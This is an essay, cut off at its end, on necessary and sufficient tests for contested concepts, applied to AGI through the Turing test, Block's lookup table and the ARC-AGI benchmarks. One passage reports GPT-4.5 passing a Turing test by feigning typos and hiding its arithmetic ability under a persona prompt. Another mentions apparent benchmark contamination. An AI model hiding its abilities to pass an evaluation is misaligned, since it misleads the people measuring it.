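# Necessary, sufficient and threshold tests for contested concepts such as general intelligence

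## Concepts, tests and the two kinds of condition

A test for a concept is a procedure for deciding whether the concept applies to something. Doctors have tests for death, and language schools have tests for fluency. Most such tests cause little philosophical trouble because their users agree closely enough about what they are testing for. Trouble arises when competent users of a concept keep disagreeing about what it applies to.

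Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with general intelligence, is a current case. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed it qualified as AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

People who disagree about what AGI is can still agree on a test for it. How much they gain by agreeing depends on whether passing the test guarantees that a system is AGI, whether failing guarantees that it isn't, and how reliable each guarantee is.

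### A concept, a definition and a test

The concept of water, its definition and a test for it are three different things. People had the concept, and could tell water from milk and sand, long before anyone could define it. Chemistry later defined water as a liquid consisting mainly of H2O. One test for water uses dry copper sulphate, a white powder that turns blue when water touches it. A person can have either the definition or the test without the other. A schoolchild, for example, can use the powder without knowing the definition.

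With AGI, the differences between the concept, the definition and the test cause more difficulty. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". This definition is not itself a test. To build one, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human mental abilities based on a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. It follows the theory in splitting cognition into ten broad abilities, including working memory, mathematics and speed, then sets tasks for each ability and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. A reader could accept the definition but object to any of these steps, for example by questioning whether speed should count for as much as reasoning.

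*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, also compares machines with educated adults and also lists ten faculties, but not the same ten. The DeepMind list treats attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking and control over it) as separate faculties, while the other list does so for mathematics and literacy. The two teams had much the same concept in mind but built different tests, so a machine could do better on one than on the other without anyone having changed their view of what AGI is.

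### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is sufficient for something if meeting it is enough, and necessary if the thing is impossible without it. Having a Fields Medal is sufficient for being a good mathematician, because the committee gives it only to good ones. It isn't necessary, because the medal goes to only a few mathematicians aged about forty or younger every four years, and there are far more good mathematicians than medals. Being able to count is necessary but not sufficient, because nobody can be a good mathematician without it, but plenty of people who can count can do little mathematics beyond that.

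The same relations hold between a test and a concept. A test is sufficient for a concept when this conditional is true:

*If a thing passes the test, then the concept applies to it.*

The contrapositive of a conditional swaps its two halves and negates both, and it is true exactly when the original is. For a sufficient test, the contrapositive is that if the concept does not apply to a thing, the thing does not pass. Neither version implies anything about whether the concept applies to a thing that fails.

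A test is necessary for a concept when the conditional runs in the opposite direction:

*If the concept applies to a thing, then the thing passes the test.*

Let P mean "the thing passes the test" and C mean "the concept applies to it". A sufficient test satisfies P → C (equivalently, ¬C → ¬P), and a necessary test satisfies C → P (equivalently, ¬P → ¬C). In practice, the contrapositive is the useful form of a necessary test, because it lets us conclude that the concept does not apply to a thing that fails. A test can be only sufficient, only necessary, both or neither.

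| The test is | Example | A pass establishes | A fail establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient only | Fields Medal, for being a good mathematician | The concept applies | Nothing |
| Necessary only | Being able to count, for being a good mathematician | Nothing | The concept does not apply |
| Both | Birth within the sound of Bow Bells, for being a Cockney (on the traditional definition) | The concept applies | The concept does not apply |
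| Neither | A mathematics degree, for being a good mathematician | Nothing | Nothing |

If a condition is neither necessary nor sufficient, no conclusion follows logically from meeting or failing it, but it can still be useful evidence. A mathematics degree, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a good mathematician, but someone trying to pick a good mathematician out of a crowd of strangers would want to know who had one.

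The rows are easy to mix up, partly because of how people hear the word "if". Gomes (2009), in *Are Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Converse Relations?*, discusses the sentence "If John wins the race, we'll celebrate". Many listeners take it to mean that there will be no celebration unless John wins, although the speaker might also celebrate if Mary returns. People can make a similar mistake with "only if". If a teacher will pass a student only if she gets an A in the final exam, people may think an A is enough, but the teacher may also require her homework. Someone who makes these mistakes about tests will treat a fail on a sufficient test as proof that the concept does not apply, or a pass on a necessary test as proof that it does.

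Necessary and sufficient conditions are also two ways of stating the same relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) illustrates with an elephant. If being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

Calling a test sufficient for AGI means claiming that nothing except an AGI will ever pass it. That claim covers every machine anyone might build, including narrow ones designed with the test in mind, and a single counterexample refutes it. People make this claim about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, when they treat it as sufficient. If a test is called necessary, the claim is instead that no AGI, however strange, will ever fail it. A blind machine that was generally intelligent in every other respect would refute this claim for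 any test that relied on sight, unless sight counts as part of general intelligence.

Some philosophers doubt that the connection always holds. "If you touch me, I'll scream" seems true as a threat, but it sounds backwards to call the scream a necessary condition of the touch. Gomes replies that the oddness comes from confusing causes with truths. The scream does not help cause the touch, but if the threat is true and there was no scream, there was no touch. This reply seems right, and it fits tests well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so, and a test result is normally the second kind. The winner of the medal was already good at mathematics, which is why she won it.

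### Three strengths of "if"

"If a thing passes, the concept applies" can be true for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what could upset it.

It can hold by meaning. If Bruno is an Italian pianist, he is a pianist, and no discovery about Bruno could make it otherwise.

A condition can be sufficient by a law of nature. Gomes borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which a dinghy will sink if it and its contents become heavier than an equal volume of water. Gomes points out that the dinghy will not sink if someone has tied it to a balloon or if the water is very shallow. On this view, sufficiency is absolute only when the link is logical, while the sufficiency of a causal condition depends on circumstances the speaker has not stated.

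A test can also be sufficient only in most cases. A woman whose pulse goes above 100 has usually been exercising hard, but an injection of adrenaline would have the same effect. The Fields Medal is this kind of test for being a good mathematician. Being chosen by a committee is not part of the meaning of "good mathematician", and no law of nature stops a committee from making a mistake, but the medal committee's record is extremely good.

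Tests designed for people mostly rely on causal or usual links between a score and an ability, and those links may not hold when a machine takes the test. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a machine with a given score on a human exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score can do. Among people, a good result in the bar exam goes with a fair amount of general competence, but this link depends partly on the unstated circumstance that no human candidate has read a large part of the internet.

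François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a system can get a high score on a task without any intelligence if its developers know the task in advance. They can build in as much knowledge of the task as they like, or train the system on as much data as they like.

The strength of the "if" can also depend on who asserts it. If someone defines AGI by its ability to do paid work, doing the work is sufficient by definition. Someone with another definition might accept the same conditional as a prediction, because they expect that nobody will find a way to build a machine that can do the work without giving it general intelligence. Only the prediction could turn out to be false, though there might be other reasons to give up the definition.

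### Four definitions of AGI

The term has two origins. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions have multiplied since, and four of them come up again and again:

- OpenAI's charter: AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
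- Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI is an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of cognitive abilities.
- Google DeepMind, in a framework by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*: AGI comes in levels, which depend on how well a system performs and on how wide a range of tasks it performs well.
- Chollet: intelligence is efficiency at turning prior knowledge and experience into new skills, and it is more general the broader the range of tasks over which this holds.

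The charter's definition makes two demands, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. The system has to be capable across many kinds of work, and it has to do the work without a person directing each step. (OpenAI has not always repeated this wording. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI as the company's mission and offers no definition of it.)

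Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, say explicitly that they are not measuring economic value. A well-educated adult cannot outperform other humans at most economically valuable work, such as surgery or electrical work. An AI that exactly matched her would therefore be an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but fall well short of OpenAI's.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the DeepMind levels, which compare a system with skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. The level below these, "Emerging", is roughly the standard of an unskilled person. The framework doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or which level counts as "AGI". "Competent" comes closest to what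 most people had meant by that term.

Chollet goes further, saying that general intelligence is a spectrum rather than "a binary property". Both the levels and Chollet's measure therefore need a cut-off before they can give a yes-or-no answer.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) shows that different definitions of AGI can lead to different verdicts on the same claim. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Judged on evidence from 2024 and 2025, it was supported only under a definition that counted task performance alone. It was not supported under the DeepMind levels, the Hendrycks definition or Chollet's, and it could not be judged under the economic definition because evidence about machines replacing workers was lacking. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the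 systems have improved a great deal since, though the definitions would still disagree about what to count.

### Essentially contested concepts

The best-known account of disagreements like this one is the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which compares two remarks about a picture. People who dispute whether it is painted in oils still agree on what oil paint is, so they know what would settle the question. If they dispute whether it is a work of art, they may have no such agreement about what art is. Gallie held that respectable arguments sustain some disputes of this second kind but no argument can resolve them, so they never end, even if no one is muddled or dishonest.

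To show how this could happen, Gallie invented a sport, similar to skittles, that has no points or official judges and in which "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin, and each has supporters who think its style is how the game should be played.

"The champions" is then an essentially contested concept, for which Gallie sets five conditions. People must use the concept to credit a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts. People must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as the achievement must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Each party must know that others use the concept differently and must have some grasp of their criteria.

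One objection is that the teams may be playing different games under one name, so Gallie added two conditions that would justify keeping the shared word. First, all the parties must look back to a common exemplar, such as an earlier team that everyone agrees played the game properly. Second, it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie also doubted that anyone could run such a championship on a points system, because there is no general principle for comparing a fine display of speed with a fine display of direction. Anyone who wants a single score for general intelligence has the same difficulty comparing memory with reasoning.

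Aguilera Briones finds that general intelligence is appraisive, complex and open to revision, and that the rival parties know they are rivals, but leaves undecided whether they share an exemplar. Human beings are an obvious candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. Chollet thinks the human intellect is highly specialised, but still regards it as the necessary frame of reference. They emphasise different things about humans. Hendrycks and colleagues look at the breadth of what an educated adult can do, while Chollet looks at how efficiently people learn. Not everyone accepts humans as an exemplar of general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

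It is less clear that general intelligence meets the appraisive condition. Gallie suspected that no purely naturalistic concept would be contested in this way, and some researchers would say that general intelligence is just a trait to be measured, like lung capacity. Aguilera Briones answers that every definition of AGI includes a judgement about which capacities count. That argument is persuasive about the choice of abilities and their weights, but less so about whether a particular machine can learn an unfamiliar game, which looks like an ordinary question of fact.

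A more deflating possibility is that "AGI" names several concepts. Aguilera Briones says that the DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet definitions are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. This is hard to reconcile with the appeal to Gallie, since the natural response to three quantities is to give them three names. But people don't seem to want separate names. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes two people who could use different words but don't: Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived when machines acquired language, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

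The logic of tests does not depend on which diagnosis is right. It requires only that AGI is a contested concept in a weaker sense than Gallie's, meaning that its competent users keep disagreeing about what falls under it even when they agree on the facts. In 2023, for example, researchers at Microsoft reported seeing "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI.

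## Tests that are sufficient but not necessary: the Turing test

Alan Turing accepted that a machine could think and still fail his test, and many critics of the test overlook this.

### What Turing claimed

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question of whether machines can think. He thought that settling it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question about a game.

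In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the now standard version, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and has to say which is the person. Typing hides voices and faces, so the machine doesn't need to look or sound human, but the interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

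Turing saw that these rules might be unfair to the machine. If a man tried to pass for a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so fail the game. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that if a machine can play the game satisfactorily anyway, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

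Turing accepted that something might think and still fail his test, but he saw this as no reason to doubt a machine that passes. Strictly, that falls short of claiming that whatever passes thinks. The better evidence that he thought a pass was enough is his reply to the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing imagined an oral examination in which the writer of a sonnet has to explain why "a summer's day" works in the first line and "a winter's day" would not. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine as "an easy contrivance" if it could keep up answers like that. Turing added that we can't feel other people's thoughts either, and that we get round this by the polite convention that everyone thinks.

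Turing also wrote in the paper that the original question, "Can machines think?", was too meaningless to deserve discussion, which makes it hard to see how passing the test could be sufficient for a "yes". Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates the difficulty by imagining a proposal to replace the question with a test of calculating square roots. We would reject this test, but only because we can compare it with what we already mean by thinking. Turing partly conceded the point when he wrote that people would disagree about whether his substitution was appropriate and that he had to listen to them.

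Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes this prediction from the test itself, because anyone running the test can change the percentage and the length. People often treat Turing's figure as the pass mark, which led to claims that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed when it fooled 33% of the judges in a 2014 competition. Another program, PC Therapist, had fooled half its judges in 1991. Both trials were very small.

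### Four readings of the test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four things people might mean by calling the Turing test a test of intelligence. Each is open to a different kind of counterexample.

| Reading | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Everything intelligent would pass, and nothing else could | An intelligent thing that fails, or an unintelligent thing that passes |
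| Logically sufficient | An unintelligent thing could not pass, even in principle | A coherent description of an unintelligent thing that passes, even if nobody could build it |
| Criterion (a defeasible sign) | Given how our world works, a pass justifies the conclusion unless something else we learn overturns it | An unintelligent thing that passes and could exist in our world |
| Probabilistic support | A pass makes intelligence more likely, by an amount that depends on how demanding the test was | Evidence that unintelligent things pass about as often as intelligent ones |

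Hardly anyone has explicitly defended the first reading, but many critics argue as if it were the only one. They point out that intelligent creatures might fail because their way of life is too different from ours or their languages follow different conventions. A machine might also have moral objections to lying, in which case the question "Are you a machine?" would end the game. These are good reasons to think that passing isn't necessary for intelligence, but they don't count against the other three readings.

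The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti take the opposite view to Turing's, that passing the test is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. The honest machine is a counterexample to the claim that passing is necessary.

Robert French argued in 1990 that a judge can expose any machine that lacks human low-level mental associations, which people pick up by living in a human body and a human culture. One of his methods relies on the fact that people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. In another, witnesses rate invented names. French expected English speakers to agree that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear and that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal. In a third, witnesses rate things as members of the wrong category, and French expected people to rate pens higher as weapons than grand pianos as wheelbarrows. He concluded that the test guarantees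 only "culturally-oriented intelligence".

But anything with culturally oriented intelligence has intelligence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. So when French objects that only human-like minds can pass, he is denying that the test is necessary and granting that it is sufficient. He also had a practical complaint, that the test would be "virtually useless" because no machine would ever pass. There were grounds for doubting this forecast even before any machine did well. People's ratings vary more than French supposed. For example, one of the encyclopedia's contributors thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear. A machine that learns from examples might also acquire the associations much as children do.

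Other objections do bear on sufficiency. Keith Gunderson argued that thinking involves many abilities and that imitation is only one of them. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The usual reply is that an open-ended conversation can test many abilities at once, since the judge can turn from arithmetic to politics to the rules of a game. This reply works as long as judges actually do so. Selmer Bringsjord objected that an unintelligent machine might pass by luck. Using hundreds of conversations instead of one reduces this from a serious problem to a very small one.

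Some people object to the idea of machine thinking itself, rather than to the test. Someone who believes that thinking requires a soul, and that machines have none, for example, will not change their mind because of anything a machine types. Turing suspected that such people "would probably not be interested in any criteria".

### Block's look-up table

In the best-known argument against sufficiency, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass the test with nothing going on inside it that anyone would want to call thought (*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, 1981). Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, but Block worked it out in full.

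Suppose the test lasts an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed, so there is a limited number of conversations that anyone could type in that time. The programmers then proceed as follows:

1. They list every possible conversation of up to an hour.
2. They keep the ones in which the witness's side is sensible from beginning to end. To decide what is sensible, they might ask what some particular person, such as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha, would have said.
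3. They store these conversations in the machine.
4. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the reply that comes next.
5. When the judge types again, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far, sends the next line, and carries on like this until the hour is up.

This machine would pass every test of up to an hour, and not by luck, because it stores a sensible reply to anything the judge could type. But it only looks up replies, and Block thought it about as intelligent as a toaster. The wit in its replies is Aunt Bertha's, just as the wit in a telephone call is the caller's.

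If such a machine is possible even in principle, something could pass the test without being intelligent, so "if it passes, it is intelligent" is not true by definition.

Defenders of logical sufficiency can reply in two ways. They can deny that the machine is possible even in principle. However, it seems easy to describe without contradiction, although philosophers disagree about whether being conceivable is enough to make something possible. Or they can say that the machine would be intelligent, since it does process information, however clumsily. But once the hour is over, the machine has no stored reply to anything, not even to a question it has just answered, and it would be strange for intelligence to end that way.

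### Shieber's reply and the size of the table

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that Block is right in principle. He replies by considering what passing the test can prove about machines that could exist in our universe, and he models his argument on interactive proofs from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another that a claim is true by answering a series of random challenges, which leave a small, calculable chance of error.

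Shieber explains this with graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Suppose Peter, who has a great deal of computing power, says that two enormous graphs have different structures, and Victoria has no practical way to check. She secretly picks one of them, shuffles its dots and asks him which graph she started from. If the structures differ, Peter can work it out. If they are the same, the shuffled graph matches both and he can only guess. His chance of guessing right in k rounds in a row is one in 2^k, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds. If Peter is right in all twenty, Victoria can be confident that he was telling the truth.

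A judge in a Turing test is in much the same position as Victoria. Shieber uses this to answer two worries, the first of which is luck. Even a machine that typed at random might occasionally produce a good conversation. Say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. The judge tries k of them, chosen at random, and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters. The probability that a machine without the general capacity gets through is then less than

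e^(−k/16)

With 100 lines of questioning this is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27.

The second worry is the table. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which means that each extra character roughly doubles the number of conversations a table has to cover. A table for conversations of n characters therefore needs about 2^n entries. Physicists have estimated that the universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits of information. Shieber generously rounds this up to 10^200 and asks how long a conversation a table of that size could cover:

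2^n = 10^200, so n = 200 × log₂10 ≈ 670 characters

A memorised table of every possible conversation would no longer fit in the universe once the conversations reached about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would be about 800 words. So a machine that reliably survives a few minutes of unrestricted questioning cannot be working from such a table.

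Block had anticipated an objection about his machine's size. He replied that the machine only needed to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it or the laws of nature ruled it out. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers the test as a definition. If someone defines a chess champion as whoever wins the most games, we can refute the definition by describing a player who wins them all by bribery, even if no such player exists. Block has also described Turing's proposal as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, one that makes intelligence entirely a matter of behaviour.

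Turing, however, said he was replacing the question rather than defining a term. If we take him at his word, the size of the lookup table matters a great deal, because his claim was about machines that might actually exist and play the game. Block and Shieber are defending different conditionals.

Block's hypothetical lookup table shows that passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence, but Shieber is right that it gives us no reason to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that passes.

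Ruling out Block's lookup table does not rule out every other kind of mimicry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Shieber acknowledges this and claims only to have defeated Block's argument. He also has to assume that anything with a general capacity for conversation and without an impossibly large memory is intelligent. Large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, have made that assumption much more controversial.

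### The experiment with GPT-4.5

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a simpler game in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that the best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In the controlled experiment reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% and 67%.

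Jones and Bergen ran the three-party game in 2025 and give the full results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). This version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. Interrogators saw the two conversations side by side, had up to five minutes, and then chose the witness they thought was human.

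The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The "persona" set also told it to behave like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included an older model, GPT-4o, with the basic instructions, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

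The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa, basic | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28 | 42 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17 | 25 | – |

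Across both groups in the five-minute tests, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the actual human. A result near 50%, like LLaMa's, is harder to interpret because inattentive interrogators would also produce it. The study included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators usually identified it as the machine.

Interrogators did no better than chance against LLaMa or GPT-5 even when conversations were extended to fifteen minutes. The drop from 73% to 59% is little guide to the effect of time, because the model also changed. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for longer conversations and better-prepared interrogators, and reports ten games in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 nine times. Ten games with an older model are weak evidence against the later results, but nobody has shown that GPT-4.5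 would have passed an hour-long test with expert interrogators.

### Why the pass did not settle the question

The experiment established that a machine can replace a person in a short typed conversation without the other party noticing. It also showed that something other than Block's table can do this. LLaMa has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual sixteen bits each. By Shieber's arithmetic, a table of that size could cover only about nine words of conversation.

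In 2007 Shieber described a widespread feeling that only orneriness could make us deny intelligence to a machine that passed a full Turing test. People were less willing to credit GPT-4.5 with intelligence, and one response was that it had not taken the full test. For example, a reader discussing *Large language models pass the Turing test* on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to withhold the verdict until a model had passed under further conditions.

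The interrogators' questions give this response some support. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge samples at random from every possible line of questioning, and small talk covers only a small part of that range. For the same reason, the experiment did not test French's claim that questions about low-level associations would expose a machine.

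Another response was that the test measures the wrong thing. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* emphasised that the model had succeeded by making typos and seeming bad at maths, and concluded that the test measures imitation. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in his sample dialogue the witness takes thirty seconds over a sum and gets it wrong by 100. Still, if a machine can improve its score by hiding an ability, the score is a poor measure of that ability.

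The results for the comparison systems support the same point. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it could do many things that ELIZA could not. GPT-4.5 went from 36% to 73% when its instructions were changed to include a persona, and a paragraph about slang is unlikely to have made it intelligent. So either it was intelligent all along and failed under the basic instructions, or it was never intelligent and passed with the persona. This version of the test therefore cannot be both necessary and sufficient, unless we count a model as passing whenever some set of instructions would get it through.

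Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. In 1950 intelligence looked like the main obstacle to seeming human, so it was natural to expect that a machine that passed would be intelligent. Computers have since become good at sums and chess, and interrogators now look for personality and style. Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. That is a reasonable defence of the models' social skill, though the models, unlike those people, had instructions to play an introverted teenager.

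When GPT-4.5 passed, anyone who had held that passing in this format and with these judges was sufficient for intelligence had to accept that it was intelligent or give up that claim. Someone who had accepted a pass only as evidence could deny that GPT-4.5 was intelligent and keep the test, saying that the evidence was weaker than they had expected. Whether it is fair to change one's mind after seeing the result depends on what one agreed to beforehand, and Turing's paper left open the length of the conversation, the choice of judges and the pass mark.

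## Tests that are necessary but not sufficient: ARC-AGI and lists of requirements

Failing a test can count against a claim of AGI even if passing it wouldn't prove the claim. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen declared that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this because o3 scored 3% on a set of visual puzzles on which the average person scored 60%. According to the post, a system must be able to solve the puzzles to be AGI, but solving them isn't enough. A commenter on a post by Milan on the same forum called human-level results on ARC-AGI-2 or its successor, ARC-AGI-3, "necessary, but not sufficient, for AGI".

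If passing these tests is necessary for AGI, one bad result is enough to show that o3 wasn't AGI, however well it wrote code or passed exams. A good result would only have removed one reason to deny that it was AGI.

### Affirming the consequent

Treating the good result as proof is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. The consequent is the "then" half of a conditional, and the fallacy is to infer the "if" half from it:

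*If a system is an AGI, it passes. This system passes. Therefore it is an AGI.*

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people who rely on AI benchmarks make this mistake. We can't tell from right answers how a machine got them, just as we can't tell from missing cookies who took them. A machine with general intelligence would give right answers, but so would one with a copy of the answer key.

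The word "requires" makes it easy to confuse necessary tests with sufficient ones. "General intelligence requires passing this test" makes the test necessary, while "passing this test requires general intelligence" makes it sufficient. Claims of the second kind have a poor record. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter, among others, thought winning at chess would require general intelligence, but chess programs won by searching through a tree of moves and replies.

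Another of Roitblat's examples is a test of common sense. A machine reads that the councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and has to say who "they" are. A program might get it right just because "feared" turns up more often near "councilmen" than near "demonstrators", although the test's designers thought this couldn't be done from word statistics.

Roitblat also says that benchmarks have no value for working out what caused a success, which goes too far. A success can be evidence for a cause without proving it, just as an empty jar doesn't prove that Ben took the cookies but is a better reason to suspect him than a full one.

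### What the ARC-AGI tasks involve

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses rules with several steps. People spend about 30 seconds on an original puzzle and about 300 on a newer one.

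ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the tests, describes the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals.

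Scores depend on the number of actions a player takes, and thinking is free. For each level that a machine completes, its score is

(human actions ÷ machine actions)²

where the human figure comes from roughly the middle of the people who completed that level. A machine that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. There is a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure, and nothing for a level the machine doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games.

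The report defines an AGI as a system that can learn "any skill a human can" and learns as efficiently as people do. Passing the test is therefore necessary by definition, because playing these games is a skill that humans can acquire. It isn't sufficient, because humans can acquire many other skills. OpenAI's definition concerns paid work, and a machine might be excellent at most jobs but very bad at wordless puzzle games. Someone who uses that definition can accept the test as necessary only as a prediction that nobody will build such a machine.

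Systems built for the puzzles show that passing ARC-AGI isn't sufficient for general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-2 in that year's competition. The winning system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The release doesn't suggest that the system is an AGI. A much smaller model, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is about twelve times o3's score, though o3 could do many things besides puzzles and the small model presumably couldn't.

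Roitblat had described a way for a machine to solve the original puzzles without reasoning. People would label every sensible grid pattern with its rule, and the machine would look the rule up. Taken literally, this has the same problem as Block's table. A 30-by-30 grid can be coloured with ten colours in 10^900 ways, and even if only a tiny fraction of these make sensible puzzles, it is hard to imagine anyone labelling them all.

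Developers can get a similar result more cheaply by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times over. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that something like this happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. It notes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a puzzle, described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC-AGI uses, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI.

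### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In March 2026 the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8%, which Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls both scandalously bad and scandalously good. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.
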